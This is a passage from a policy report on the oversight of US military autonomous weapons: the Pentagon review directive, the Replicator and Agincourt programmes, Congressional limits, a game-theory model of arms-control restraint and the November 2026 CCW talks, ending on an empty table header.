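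The Pentagon's practice may still be stricter than its rule. An official told Bloomberg in June that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", but the department can change that practice without amending the directive. The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, which the military approved without telling the public, warns that fast-moving wars and rivals' AI may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

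### How many weapons have gone through it

Public evidence covers only the directive's first decade. Before the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

The Pentagon has said very little publicly since. In September 2023 a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. Congress gets more information, because the defence act for 2024 requires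 the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and the act for 2025 requires periodic reports to the committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

Ten years without a full review could mean that the procedure discouraged people from proposing risky weapons, that the services had no use for such weapons yet, or that the exemptions covered everything they wanted. The last explanation fits the best-known American examples, since Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot all defend crewed ships or bases. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and there is no public case in which the review stopped a bad weapon or let one through.

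The procedure may have been part of the problem, because the 2012 version was vague about how to apply for approval. The 2023 version added the flow chart and the working group without imposing major new limits. Experts told Breaking Defense that these changes turned an amorphous process into one that officials could use. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a Washington organisation that supports arms limits, thought the revision was meant "to give a green light to commanders and project managers". Clear rules can encourage weapons developers more than vague ones, because developers then know what will get them approval.

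### Replicator's missing thousands

The Pentagon soon tried to buy autonomous systems in large numbers. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who had signed the revised directive, announced a programme called Replicator to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. She promised thousands of autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose, for use in the air, at sea and elsewhere within 18 to 24 months. Hicks planned to spend about $500 million a year on the programme for two years.

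By August 2025 the military had received hundreds of systems rather than thousands. The Wall Street Journal reported that some were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to make in the quantities required. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could control large numbers of drones from different companies at once. Its 2026 contest for software that lets one operator direct many kinds of vehicle is meant to solve this problem.

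These obstacles were industrial and technical, and nobody has publicly blamed the 3000.09 review. Many of the systems probably did not need it. The first weapon the Pentagon named was the Switchblade 600, a small missile that circles until its operator picks a target. A press release can call a system "autonomous" because it flies itself, even if it is semi-autonomous under the directive. Replicator's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether careful review slows weapons purchases.

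In 2025 the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which came under Special Operations Command, took over Replicator's work. According to *Under new management* (Williams 2026), in July 2026 Hegseth put one official, who reports directly to the department's leadership, in charge of unmanned offensive and defensive systems.

### Project Agincourt and the new command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a larger reorganisation: a military command for autonomous warfare under a four-star officer. The team planning it is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army. Hegseth used the comparison to argue that cheap drones can defeat expensive weapons. Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief who used to develop uncrewed systems.

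Their memorandum of 30 November sets the schedule, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Guidance goes to the forces; the services start work on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Talks with Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment |
| 7 January 2027 | The Pentagon sends the president its choice of commander |
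| 1 October 2027 | The command reaches initial operational capability |

Sources disagree on how much of this needs Congress's approval. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as Donald Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The commander would need Senate confirmation, and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The memorandum allows for a refusal by noting that the secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

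The command's mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and at scale. Its published mission statement mentions neither human judgment nor the review, but this isn't evidence that it intends to evade them, since the directive binds every part of the department, including combatant commands. The command does change the balance of power inside the Pentagon, because the officials who approve weapons would face a four-star commander whose success depends on fielding them fast. Agincourt's leaders also report directly to Hegseth.

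Much of what the services plan would not need the senior review. National Law Review reports that Army guidance of 1 October calls for autonomous resupply boats, reconnaissance, obstacle-clearing vehicles and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028. The directive does not cover an unarmed boat that steers itself. The guidance also lists "autonomous fires", meaning artillery or missiles. Whether those need the review depends on whether a person still selects each target.

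### The order to rewrite the directive

The directive is also under revision. Trump's memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, allowed 90 days for the update. That period ended on 3 September, and no new text was public by the beginning of December. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, since it revised its targeting doctrine this year without announcing it. But the 2023 directive was public, and keeping its successor secret would break with that practice.

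The update requires the secretary of defense to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Annual review might be sensible because, as Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS, any policy on this technology can be outdated six months later. It could let the Pentagon tighten a rule after an accident, but it could also let each administration loosen the rules as soon as they become inconvenient.

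The order gives some indication of what the update will contain. The White House wants the update to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and to match a policy of removing unnecessary barriers and adopting AI faster. The policy also requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is a weaker standard than requiring a person to approve each attack, because the correction can come after the system has hit the wrong target. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", but it also does not tell the Pentagon to delete the phrase from the directive.

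The memorandum also cancelled the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred using AI to take people out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. But the new memorandum orders intelligence and defence agencies to prepare standard methods for testing AI and calls for a test range. Both would help reviewers by producing evidence for them to judge.

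Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, objected within a week. Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hurried update could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked how the Pentagon would prevent them. He also warned that an enemy that knew how to fool a hastily fielded weapon might deliberately cause an accident, so that a host country would restrict or close bases that American forces depend on. Defenders of faster fielding usually compare the risk of using a weapon with the risk of not having it, and leave out the possible loss of a base. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, and had not heard back when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter.

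Some commanders are cautious too. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI determining what targets to hit, but that people first need confidence that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered" (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). The directive already applies a similar test.

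### What Congress might write into law

A law would be harder to change than a directive, which the department can rewrite by itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for 2027 on 10 June that contains several limits on military AI. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military to use AI to

- decide whether to use a nuclear weapon
- track people or groups in the United States whose activities the Constitution protects
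- plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The bill would also turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving such weapons to Congress and share details of its safety tests. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat who wrote some of the provisions, argues that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm".

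The bill's wording falls short of that. It repeats the directive's least precise phrase without defining it, so a commander who approved a target list without looking at the evidence could claim to have exercised judgment. The nuclear rule is the clearest of the three provisions. The incident reports would probably do more than the general phrase, because they would give legislators the first regular evidence of whether approved weapons work as their reviewers expected.

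The House's version of the bill has fewer such rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, and the two chambers have to agree on one text. The Senate committee's bill would also allow for more autonomy. Section 917 would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command much like the one Hegseth wants, with its own budget line and career fields but narrower buying powers. The command could also run operational tests. If it tested a weapon it wanted quickly, the reviewers would depend on evidence from an interested party, unless the Pentagon's independent testing office kept a strong role.

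### Can review replace a ban?

One argument for reviewing autonomous weapons instead of banning them is that it is hard to define what to ban. Changing a setting can make a drone autonomous, and the same turret can shoot at missiles or at people. Officials who review each weapon and its intended use can tell these cases apart, and they can limit their approval to a certain area and duration.

Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that the current text was written to adapt to new technology, and that he is not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. That is partly convincing, since soldiers do not want weapons that attack their own side. But the Army also wanted a reliable Patriot, and it entered the 2003 war with an automatic mode that an expert had warned it about eleven years earlier. Reliability is also a weaker safeguard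 for civilians than for troops, because a weapon can work exactly as designed and still kill bystanders its commander was willing to risk.

Horowitz, a leading defender of the directive, wants Congress to write the human role in decisions on force into law. He does not think self-interest and a policy the Pentagon can rewrite are enough.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) goes much further and calls on governments to agree on binding international rules. The organisation took the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's contract limits as a clear sign that the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The dispute alone is weak support for that conclusion, since the Pentagon objected mainly to a company setting the limits. Better evidence is that the government cancelled its own earlier guidance, ordered a rewrite within 90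 days and revised its targeting doctrine out of public view.

Secrecy weakens the case for review more than any single decision does. One autonomous attack on a person would show that a state had broken a ban. If a review fails, outsiders may learn only that an approved weapon had an accident, not what error rate officials had accepted or whether a waiver had let the weapon skip the review. The Pentagon could fix much of this without revealing how any weapon works by publishing how many weapons it reviewed, rejected and waived each year.

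Aguirre's proposal also relies on review for some AI systems, so review is compatible with tool-only limits. But he would require independent audits, whereas the Pentagon's reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon and decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Congress could bring the Pentagon's procedure closer to his by appointing outside auditors with security clearances and requiring a stated error rate for each approved use.

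Even a strict weapons review would miss mistakes made earlier in the kill chain. In the first days of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. NDTV reported that the attack killed an estimated 120 children. If people chose that target from a list and a guided missile flew to it, the directive's senior review would not have applied, even if a language model had put the school on the list. CSIS argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring targeting software under the rules. That would cover far more of the ways AI can cause a wrongful strike, but it would also multiply the work of a small group of senior reviewers.

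General AI systems need yet another kind of review. The approvers judge a weapon against a defined target, area and use, but a general agent is valuable because its uses are not defined in advance. LawAI reports that the defence act for 2026 created a separate body, the AI Futures Steering Committee, in which senior Pentagon officials are to develop policy on evaluating and managing the risks of advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. The act also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses.

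## Why rival states hesitate to accept limits

A government that would prefer that no one had autonomous weapons may still build them if it expects a rival to build them first. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when that fear should make a limit fail and when it should not.

### A game between two states

Suppose two rival states each choose between restraint, where a person selects every target, and autonomy, where some weapons select their own. The table gives the payoff to the state in the rows.

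| | Rival restrains itself | Rival adopts autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains itself | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| State adopts autonomy | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A state scores 5 if it alone has autonomous weapons, 3 if neither state has them, 1 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. These numbers are invented, and only their order and rough spacing matter. If the states chose only once, each would do better by adopting the weapons whatever the other did (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Both would therefore adopt them and score 1, although they would have scored 3 if both had held back.

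Real rivals face each other for decades, so a state that cheats on an agreement can expect an answer. Suppose each state values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now. Lasting restraint is then worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). If one state cheats, its rival notices nothing for *k* periods and then adopts autonomy for good. The cheater collects T for *k* periods and P from then on, which is worth

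(T(1 − δ^*k*) + Pδ^*k*) / (1 − δ)

Restraint lasts if it is worth at least as much as cheating, and rearranging gives

δ^*k* ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If δ is 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.53 after six periods and 0.48 after seven, so restraint fails once *k* exceeds 6. Lasting restraint is worth 30 in total, compared with 28.7 for six periods of unseen cheating and 30.9 for seven.

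δ also reflects how sure a government is that it will survive. A government that fears losing a war this year puts little weight on an arms race in the next decade. If a period is a year, a government with a δ of 0.7 would cheat if it expected to go unnoticed for two years rather than six, which leaves less time to catch it. The formula also assumes that the rival survives to retaliate, but a state that wins the war in the meantime never receives P.

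### Why a software change is hard to catch

States can use satellites to watch a rival build a warship for years, but a drone that already recognises vehicles may need only a software update to attack them without human approval. Ukrainian investigators learned only from wreckage that the V2U drone had no modem, and they would not have had that wreckage in peacetime.

Governments also reveal little voluntarily. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires China to review new weapons, but the Lieber Institute finds that China discloses very little about these reviews and that other major powers are similarly secretive. Outsiders therefore rely mostly on each state's own assessment of whether it complies.

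Inspections would shorten *k*, but Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring close enough to reveal cheating can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. This problem is severe for targeting software, because an inspector who learned which shapes cause a drone to attack would know how to build a decoy or disguise a truck.

Software's ease of change also favours restraint, because a state that notices cheating can respond quickly. If it has lock-on drones and has already tested autonomous target selection, it might switch to it within weeks, rather than spend ten years on a new aircraft. This makes being the only restrained state less dangerous, but it also means that both sides would keep nearly everything they need to cheat.

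### When restraint is easier

The threshold in the formula is the gain from cheating (T − R) divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from ending mutual restraint (R − P). The table shows how long cheating can go undetected before restraint fails, with δ still at 0.9. In the last two rows, accidents reduce each side's payoff by the stated amount in every period in which at least one side has autonomous weapons.

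| Case | T | R | P | Threshold | Longest unseen cheating that restraint survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| Autonomy gives a decisive advantage | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.78 | 2 periods |
| Little advantage, costly arms race | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 15 periods |
| Little advantage, cheap arms race | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| Accidents cost each side 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 13 periods |
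| Accidents cost each side 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | −1.5 | Below 0 | No limit |

A small advantage is therefore not enough to make restraint last. If an arms race would also do little harm, the threat of one deters nobody, and the result is the same as with the original numbers.

In the last row, accidents are so harmful that no state wants to be the only one with autonomous weapons, but a state may still arm out of fear. Its payoff from being the only restrained state, S, is now −2.5 because it suffers the accidents too, and mutual autonomy gives −1.5. If it had to choose once, it would do better to arm if it thought its rival was more than one-third likely to be arming already. Such states need reassurance more than a threat of retaliation.

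The military value of letting software choose targets depends on where it is used. Near the front in Ukraine, a pilot can usually choose the target before software takes over, so letting the software choose adds little. It adds a great deal deep behind the front, where links fail before a pilot has seen anything. A government could therefore accept limits near the front and refuse them deep behind it without contradicting itself.

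### Weapons that states gave up and weapons they kept

| Weapon | Limit | Result | Could others see a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind permanently | Held, with no widespread use | Yes, from the injuries |
| Biological weapons | 1972 convention bans possession | Most states complied; the Soviet Union cheated for almost two decades | Rarely |
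| Anti-personnel mines | 1997 treaty bans use, stockpiling, production and transfer | Most states joined, several major powers did not, and some have left | Yes, once someone laid them |
| Submarines attacking merchant ships | 1930 and 1936 rules required them to put crews in safety first | Collapsed in the Second World War | Yes |
| Bombing from the air | 1899 declaration banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years | France and Germany, among others, refused to renew it in 1907 | Yes |

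In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compare past attempts to limit weapons. They find that a limit has to be both desirable and feasible. Its desirability depends on how horrible the weapon seems relative to its military value. Its feasibility depends on factors such as how clear the line is, whether states can tell if others comply, and how many states have to cooperate.

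The limits on submarines and aircraft failed even though violations were visible. The rule requiring submarines to rescue crews made them surface and lose their main protection, which removed most of their value as weapons. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The ban on blinding lasers took much less away from armies, which had other ways to disable soldiers and could keep their laser rangefinders. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that states banned these lasers before they were widely used, and wants them to do the same with autonomous weapons. Time for that may already be running out, since Russia has launched drones that probably choose their own targets.

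Restraint can survive a very long *k*, as the American record on biological weapons shows. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, partly because it doubted the weapons' usefulness. The 1972 convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. The American government had long suspected cheating but did not restart its own programme. It had nuclear weapons for deterrence and saw little to gain from biological ones, so T was close to R. The Soviet leadership evidently saw more to gain, so two rivals can sign the same treaty with different payoffs.

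Clear lines matter because states often have to agree without trusting each other. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that "no gas" was an easier rule to keep in wartime than any rule allowing some gas in some places, since nobody could say where the limit on partial use would be. A ban on weapons that select their own targets is less clear than it looks, because a fire-and-forget missile or a swarm assigned a group of tanks falls near the line, as the Pentagon's definitions show.

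### The states that left the mine ban

The ban on anti-personnel mines has lost members, even though it draws a clear line and the mines are easy to detect and strongly stigmatized. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Al-Monitor (2026) attributes these withdrawals to Russian threats. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, which does not let a state's withdrawal take effect while that state is at war.

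The five states that left gave six months' notice rather than cheating in secret. They left because they no longer wanted to be the restrained side against a neighbour that had never joined and had mined large parts of Ukraine. In the game's terms, they were moving from S to P. Restraint had been a small disadvantage as long as a land war seemed remote, and Finland and Poland had become parties only in 2012.

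Most members stayed, however. Late in 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 159 to 1, with 19 abstentions and only Russia opposed, for a resolution supporting the mine treaty, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The ban also influenced the United States, which never joined it but hardly used these mines after the 1991 Gulf War, though it supplied them to Ukraine in 2024. The episode suggests that a ban on autonomous weapons without Russia would last longest among states that Russia does not threaten.

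### The expert group in Geneva

According to a UN Foundation fellow in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, the UN debate on autonomous weapons began in 2013 with a report to the Human Rights Council by Christof Heyns, its special rapporteur on unlawful killings. Since May 2014, states have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively cruel or indiscriminate. The CCW has 128 parties, and each of its protocols covers one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers, or its remains.

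An expert group of government representatives conducts most of the international talks on autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, 80 to 100 governments usually attend, including all the major military powers. The group has agreed on 11 guiding principles and several reports, none of them binding. It decides by consensus, which in practice gives every party a veto. Human Rights Watch (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting this.

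By early 2026 the group's draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that on 5 September the parties agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Three weeks later, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had forced out a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) says the Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, which is good evidence about what happened in a closed negotiation.

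A rule requiring human review would have gone much further than American policy, which doesn't specify how much human judgment is needed. It would have ruled out search drones and most pre-delegation. But the group deals with weapons, so even a strict rule would not have covered a general agent that breaks into networks.

### How states voted and what they want

The General Assembly cannot make binding weapons law, but its votes show where states stand. Each autumn since 2023, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons, and the full Assembly has voted on it in December.

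| Year | Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 for |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166 for |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining |

Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) records that the resolution in the 2025 committee vote warned of an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. It called on the CCW's parties to finish a set of elements for an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". The committee approved a fourth resolution in October 2026 with 163 votes in favour. These majorities are large partly because a vote in favour requires little of most governments, many of which have no autonomous weapons programme to give up.

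The states that have something to give up have moved in different directions. United Nations records list the states that voted against or abstained, so a state on neither list voted in favour or did not vote.

| State | 2023, committee | 2025, full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| United States | In favour | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | Against | In favour or not voting |
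| Israel | Abstained | Against |
| Ukraine | In favour or not voting | In favour or not voting |

The United States wants non-binding guidelines, drafted over five years, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. A Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters that the department was not convinced existing law was insufficient, and that autonomous weapons might endanger civilians less than conventional ones (KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*). That could be true of a weapon that identifies its targets well, but a rule requiring proof of accuracy would still allow it. Washington also supported a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025 as a step towards "global governance", the Arms Control Association reports.

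Russia opposes binding rules most consistently and has voted against every resolution on the subject. It would also have the most to change immediately, because it uses the V2U.

**China** has long said it supports a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would barely restrict it. In a 2018 paper to the expert group, it listed their characteristics, including that they cannot be stopped once started and can evolve by themselves. Hardly any army wants such a weapon, and the ban would not cover a search drone with an off switch. In 2024 China, India and the United Kingdom supported focusing the expert group's talks on definitions, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. States need a definition to know what they are banning, but a long argument over definitions also delays the ban.

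**India** prefers national guidelines or existing law, according to Amnesty International, as cited by KSL. It is firmer on nuclear weapons, and in October 2026 its delegate told the UN that humans should make any decision to use them (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

Сизов, citing the Guardian, lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol in November 2026. Ukraine's forces wanted as much autonomy as possible, but supporting a protocol commits the country to little, because each CCW protocol binds only the states that separately consent to it. Ukraine could wait to see whether Russia joined, and stay out if it did not, rather than risk being bound by limits that Russia had not accepted. Many versions of a treaty would also allow most Ukrainian drone attacks, because people choose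 the targets.

More than 100 states want a treaty on autonomous weapons, including NATO members such as Belgium, France, Germany and Italy. The ICRC wants the treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Under those rules, navies could keep using the ship-mounted Phalanx system, at least against missiles.

A state can accept a limit and still oppose a resolution about it. In 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against, although all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The resolution tied its demand to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which may explain part of their opposition. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents had also affirmed that people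 should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither side could verify the other's promise, but a leader gains little from letting software start a nuclear war, so neither had much reason to break its own.

### The review conference of November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The best remaining chance of that was the CCW's five-yearly review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the main committees suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

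Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end. No other state backed the demand. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Delegates spent most of the rest of the conference trying to find words that Russia and the United States would accept.

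*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies confirm the outcome. The original proposal was to "negotiate" a "protocol", the CCW's term for a binding agreement. By Thursday evening, its main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday night, supporters replaced "protocol" with an "instrument" containing binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. There were also rumours among delegates that the Russian team had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

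The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years, and the expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said the path to a binding agreement was still open (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Nothing in the mandate rules out a treaty, but any party can still block one in 2028, and no state that opposed negotiations has publicly given a reason to expect it to change its position.

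Supporters could instead write a treaty without the objectors, as other states did for mines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008. The expert group's chair warned in March that some countries might do so if the CCW failed, according to Le Poidevin. Such a treaty could set stricter rules and perhaps stigmatise the weapons. But Russia's neighbours would still have to decide whether to join when Russia had not.

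### Reasons an army might hold back anyway

In the game, autonomy is an advantage to whoever has it, but an unreliable weapon can hurt its own side. A commander may therefore restrict such a weapon without any treaty or inspection.

Friendly fire is the most obvious reason for militaries to limit autonomous weapons, and it led the US Air Force to restrict Patriot during the 2003 Iraq war. Commanders also need to know what a weapon will do so they can plan around it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. Infantry cannot safely advance into an area where their own drones are still searching for targets, unless the drones reliably recognise them or run out of battery first.

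Software errors also repeat. A tired pilot might mistake a friendly truck for an enemy one, but a thousand drones with the same flawed network may all make that mistake on the same morning. An enemy who finds a flaw can use it against the whole fleet until engineers fix it.

Rivals who are not yet at war have reason to worry about escalation. Suppose uncrewed patrol boats from two hostile navies meet 20 times a day, and the software mistakes an encounter for an attack and fires once in 10,000 times. Over a year, the chance of at least one mistaken shot is about 52 per cent. If a person has to approve each shot and stops nine mistakes out of ten, the chance falls to 7 per cent. If the other side's boats return fire automatically, the first mistake could turn into a battle before an officer on either side knows about it.

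One case for keeping a person in such decisions comes from September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. People also make such mistakes, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did five years later when it shot down an Iranian airliner, so a person helps mainly when there is time to question the machine's warning.

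Rivals have acted on shared interests of this kind before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing and colliding with each other at sea. They remained rivals, but both had reason to avoid an unintended war. Each navy could see at once when the other broke the rules, and neither gave up any weapons.

These reasons weaken as recognition software improves, and they matter less to an army that tolerates its own heavy losses. Russia's use of a drone that probably selects its own targets, despite decoys and confusing traffic, suggests that some commanders already consider the errors acceptable. Those commanders are deterred only by how the other side might respond, which depends on how soon it notices.

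## Which forms of tool-only limit could survive military demand

Whether armed forces could accept a tool-only limit depends on its design. A ban on lock-on guidance would take away weapons that both armies in Ukraine already use, while a ban on general agents would affect almost none of their drones. Five designs cover most of the range.

Constant direction is the strictest form of tool-only limit. It bars any AI system, however narrow, from acting unless a person is directing it at that moment. It has no obvious advocate, since Karnofsky meant his test for very general systems.

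A narrow-autonomy limit allows narrow systems to act on their own but forbids systems that are both autonomous and general. Aguirre's proposal comes closest to it. Below his computing cap, he relies on strict liability and official approval rather than a flat ban. But he also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a plan based on categorical prohibitions that would put all frontier AI development under one international body.

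Human selection means that a person chooses every target and software may do the rest. The nearest proposal in Congress is Democratic Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act. According to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*, the bill would give a human commander the final say on any action an autonomous weapon takes and require detailed records of how the military selected its targets. This is looser than human selection, since a commander who can veto an attack arguably has the final say without having chosen the target.

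Bounded autonomy lets machines choose targets, but only within limits on target type, area and duration, and under human supervision. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes this position, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets it out in detail.

Finally, a tool-only limit could exempt the military and apply only to civilian AI. The European Union's AI Act shows how such an exemption works, although the Act is not a tool-only limit. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it still covers a model that a company also sells to hospitals. Aguirre counts the exemption among the Act's flaws.

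### What the Red Cross would allow

The ICRC would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people directly. A drone that picks out a tank attacks an object, even with a crew inside, but a drone that hunts soldiers on foot would be illegal. All other autonomous weapons would have to stay within limits on

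- the type of target, which ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* suggests confining to objects that are military by nature
- how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates
- the situation, which must not include civilians or civilian objects
- supervision, so that a person can step in and switch the weapon off, or, where necessary, the weapon destroys or disables itself

The legal reasoning behind these limits starts from the laws of war, which require a human commander to judge whether an attack is lawful. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not know which target it will strike, so the ICRC argues that the commander has to judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. A commander can do this for a gun that fires at missiles over open sea for ten minutes, but hardly for a drone looking for vans, because a van is a lawful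 target only while soldiers are using it.

Armed forces already do much of this. The ICRC finds that they typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. The Phalanx gun on a warship fits these conditions, but Russia's V2U drone does not, because it searches far behind the front, where civilians drive, and later V2Us had no link for supervising them. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, unlike the Pentagon. The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that lock on to a target a person has already chosen, and software that only advises commanders.

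How strict the rules are in practice would depend on how two terms are interpreted. The first is "explain". If it means that engineers must be able to say why a neural network gave a particular picture a high score, the ban on unpredictable weapons would cover almost every drone with modern recognition software. If it means that tests have established how often the weapon errs and under what conditions, a well-tested drone would pass. The ICRC's clearest example of an unpredictable weapon is one whose software keeps learning after activation, which Ukrainian developers avoid by retraining between missions. The second term is "where necessary". An uncrewed submarine could comply if disabling itself after a few hours satisfies the rule, but not if the rule also requires live supervision.

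### The five designs against the six pressures

In the table below, a limit "holds" if an armed force could comply and lose little. It "holds at a cost" if the force could do the job another way, with more people, more money or more missed targets. It "breaks" if complying means giving up something the force considers essential, so that it would probably refuse the rule or cheat. Under a military exemption the armed forces lose nothing, so the verdicts in that column apply to the civilian limit.

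| Pressure | Constant direction | Narrow autonomy | Human selection | Bounded autonomy | Military exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
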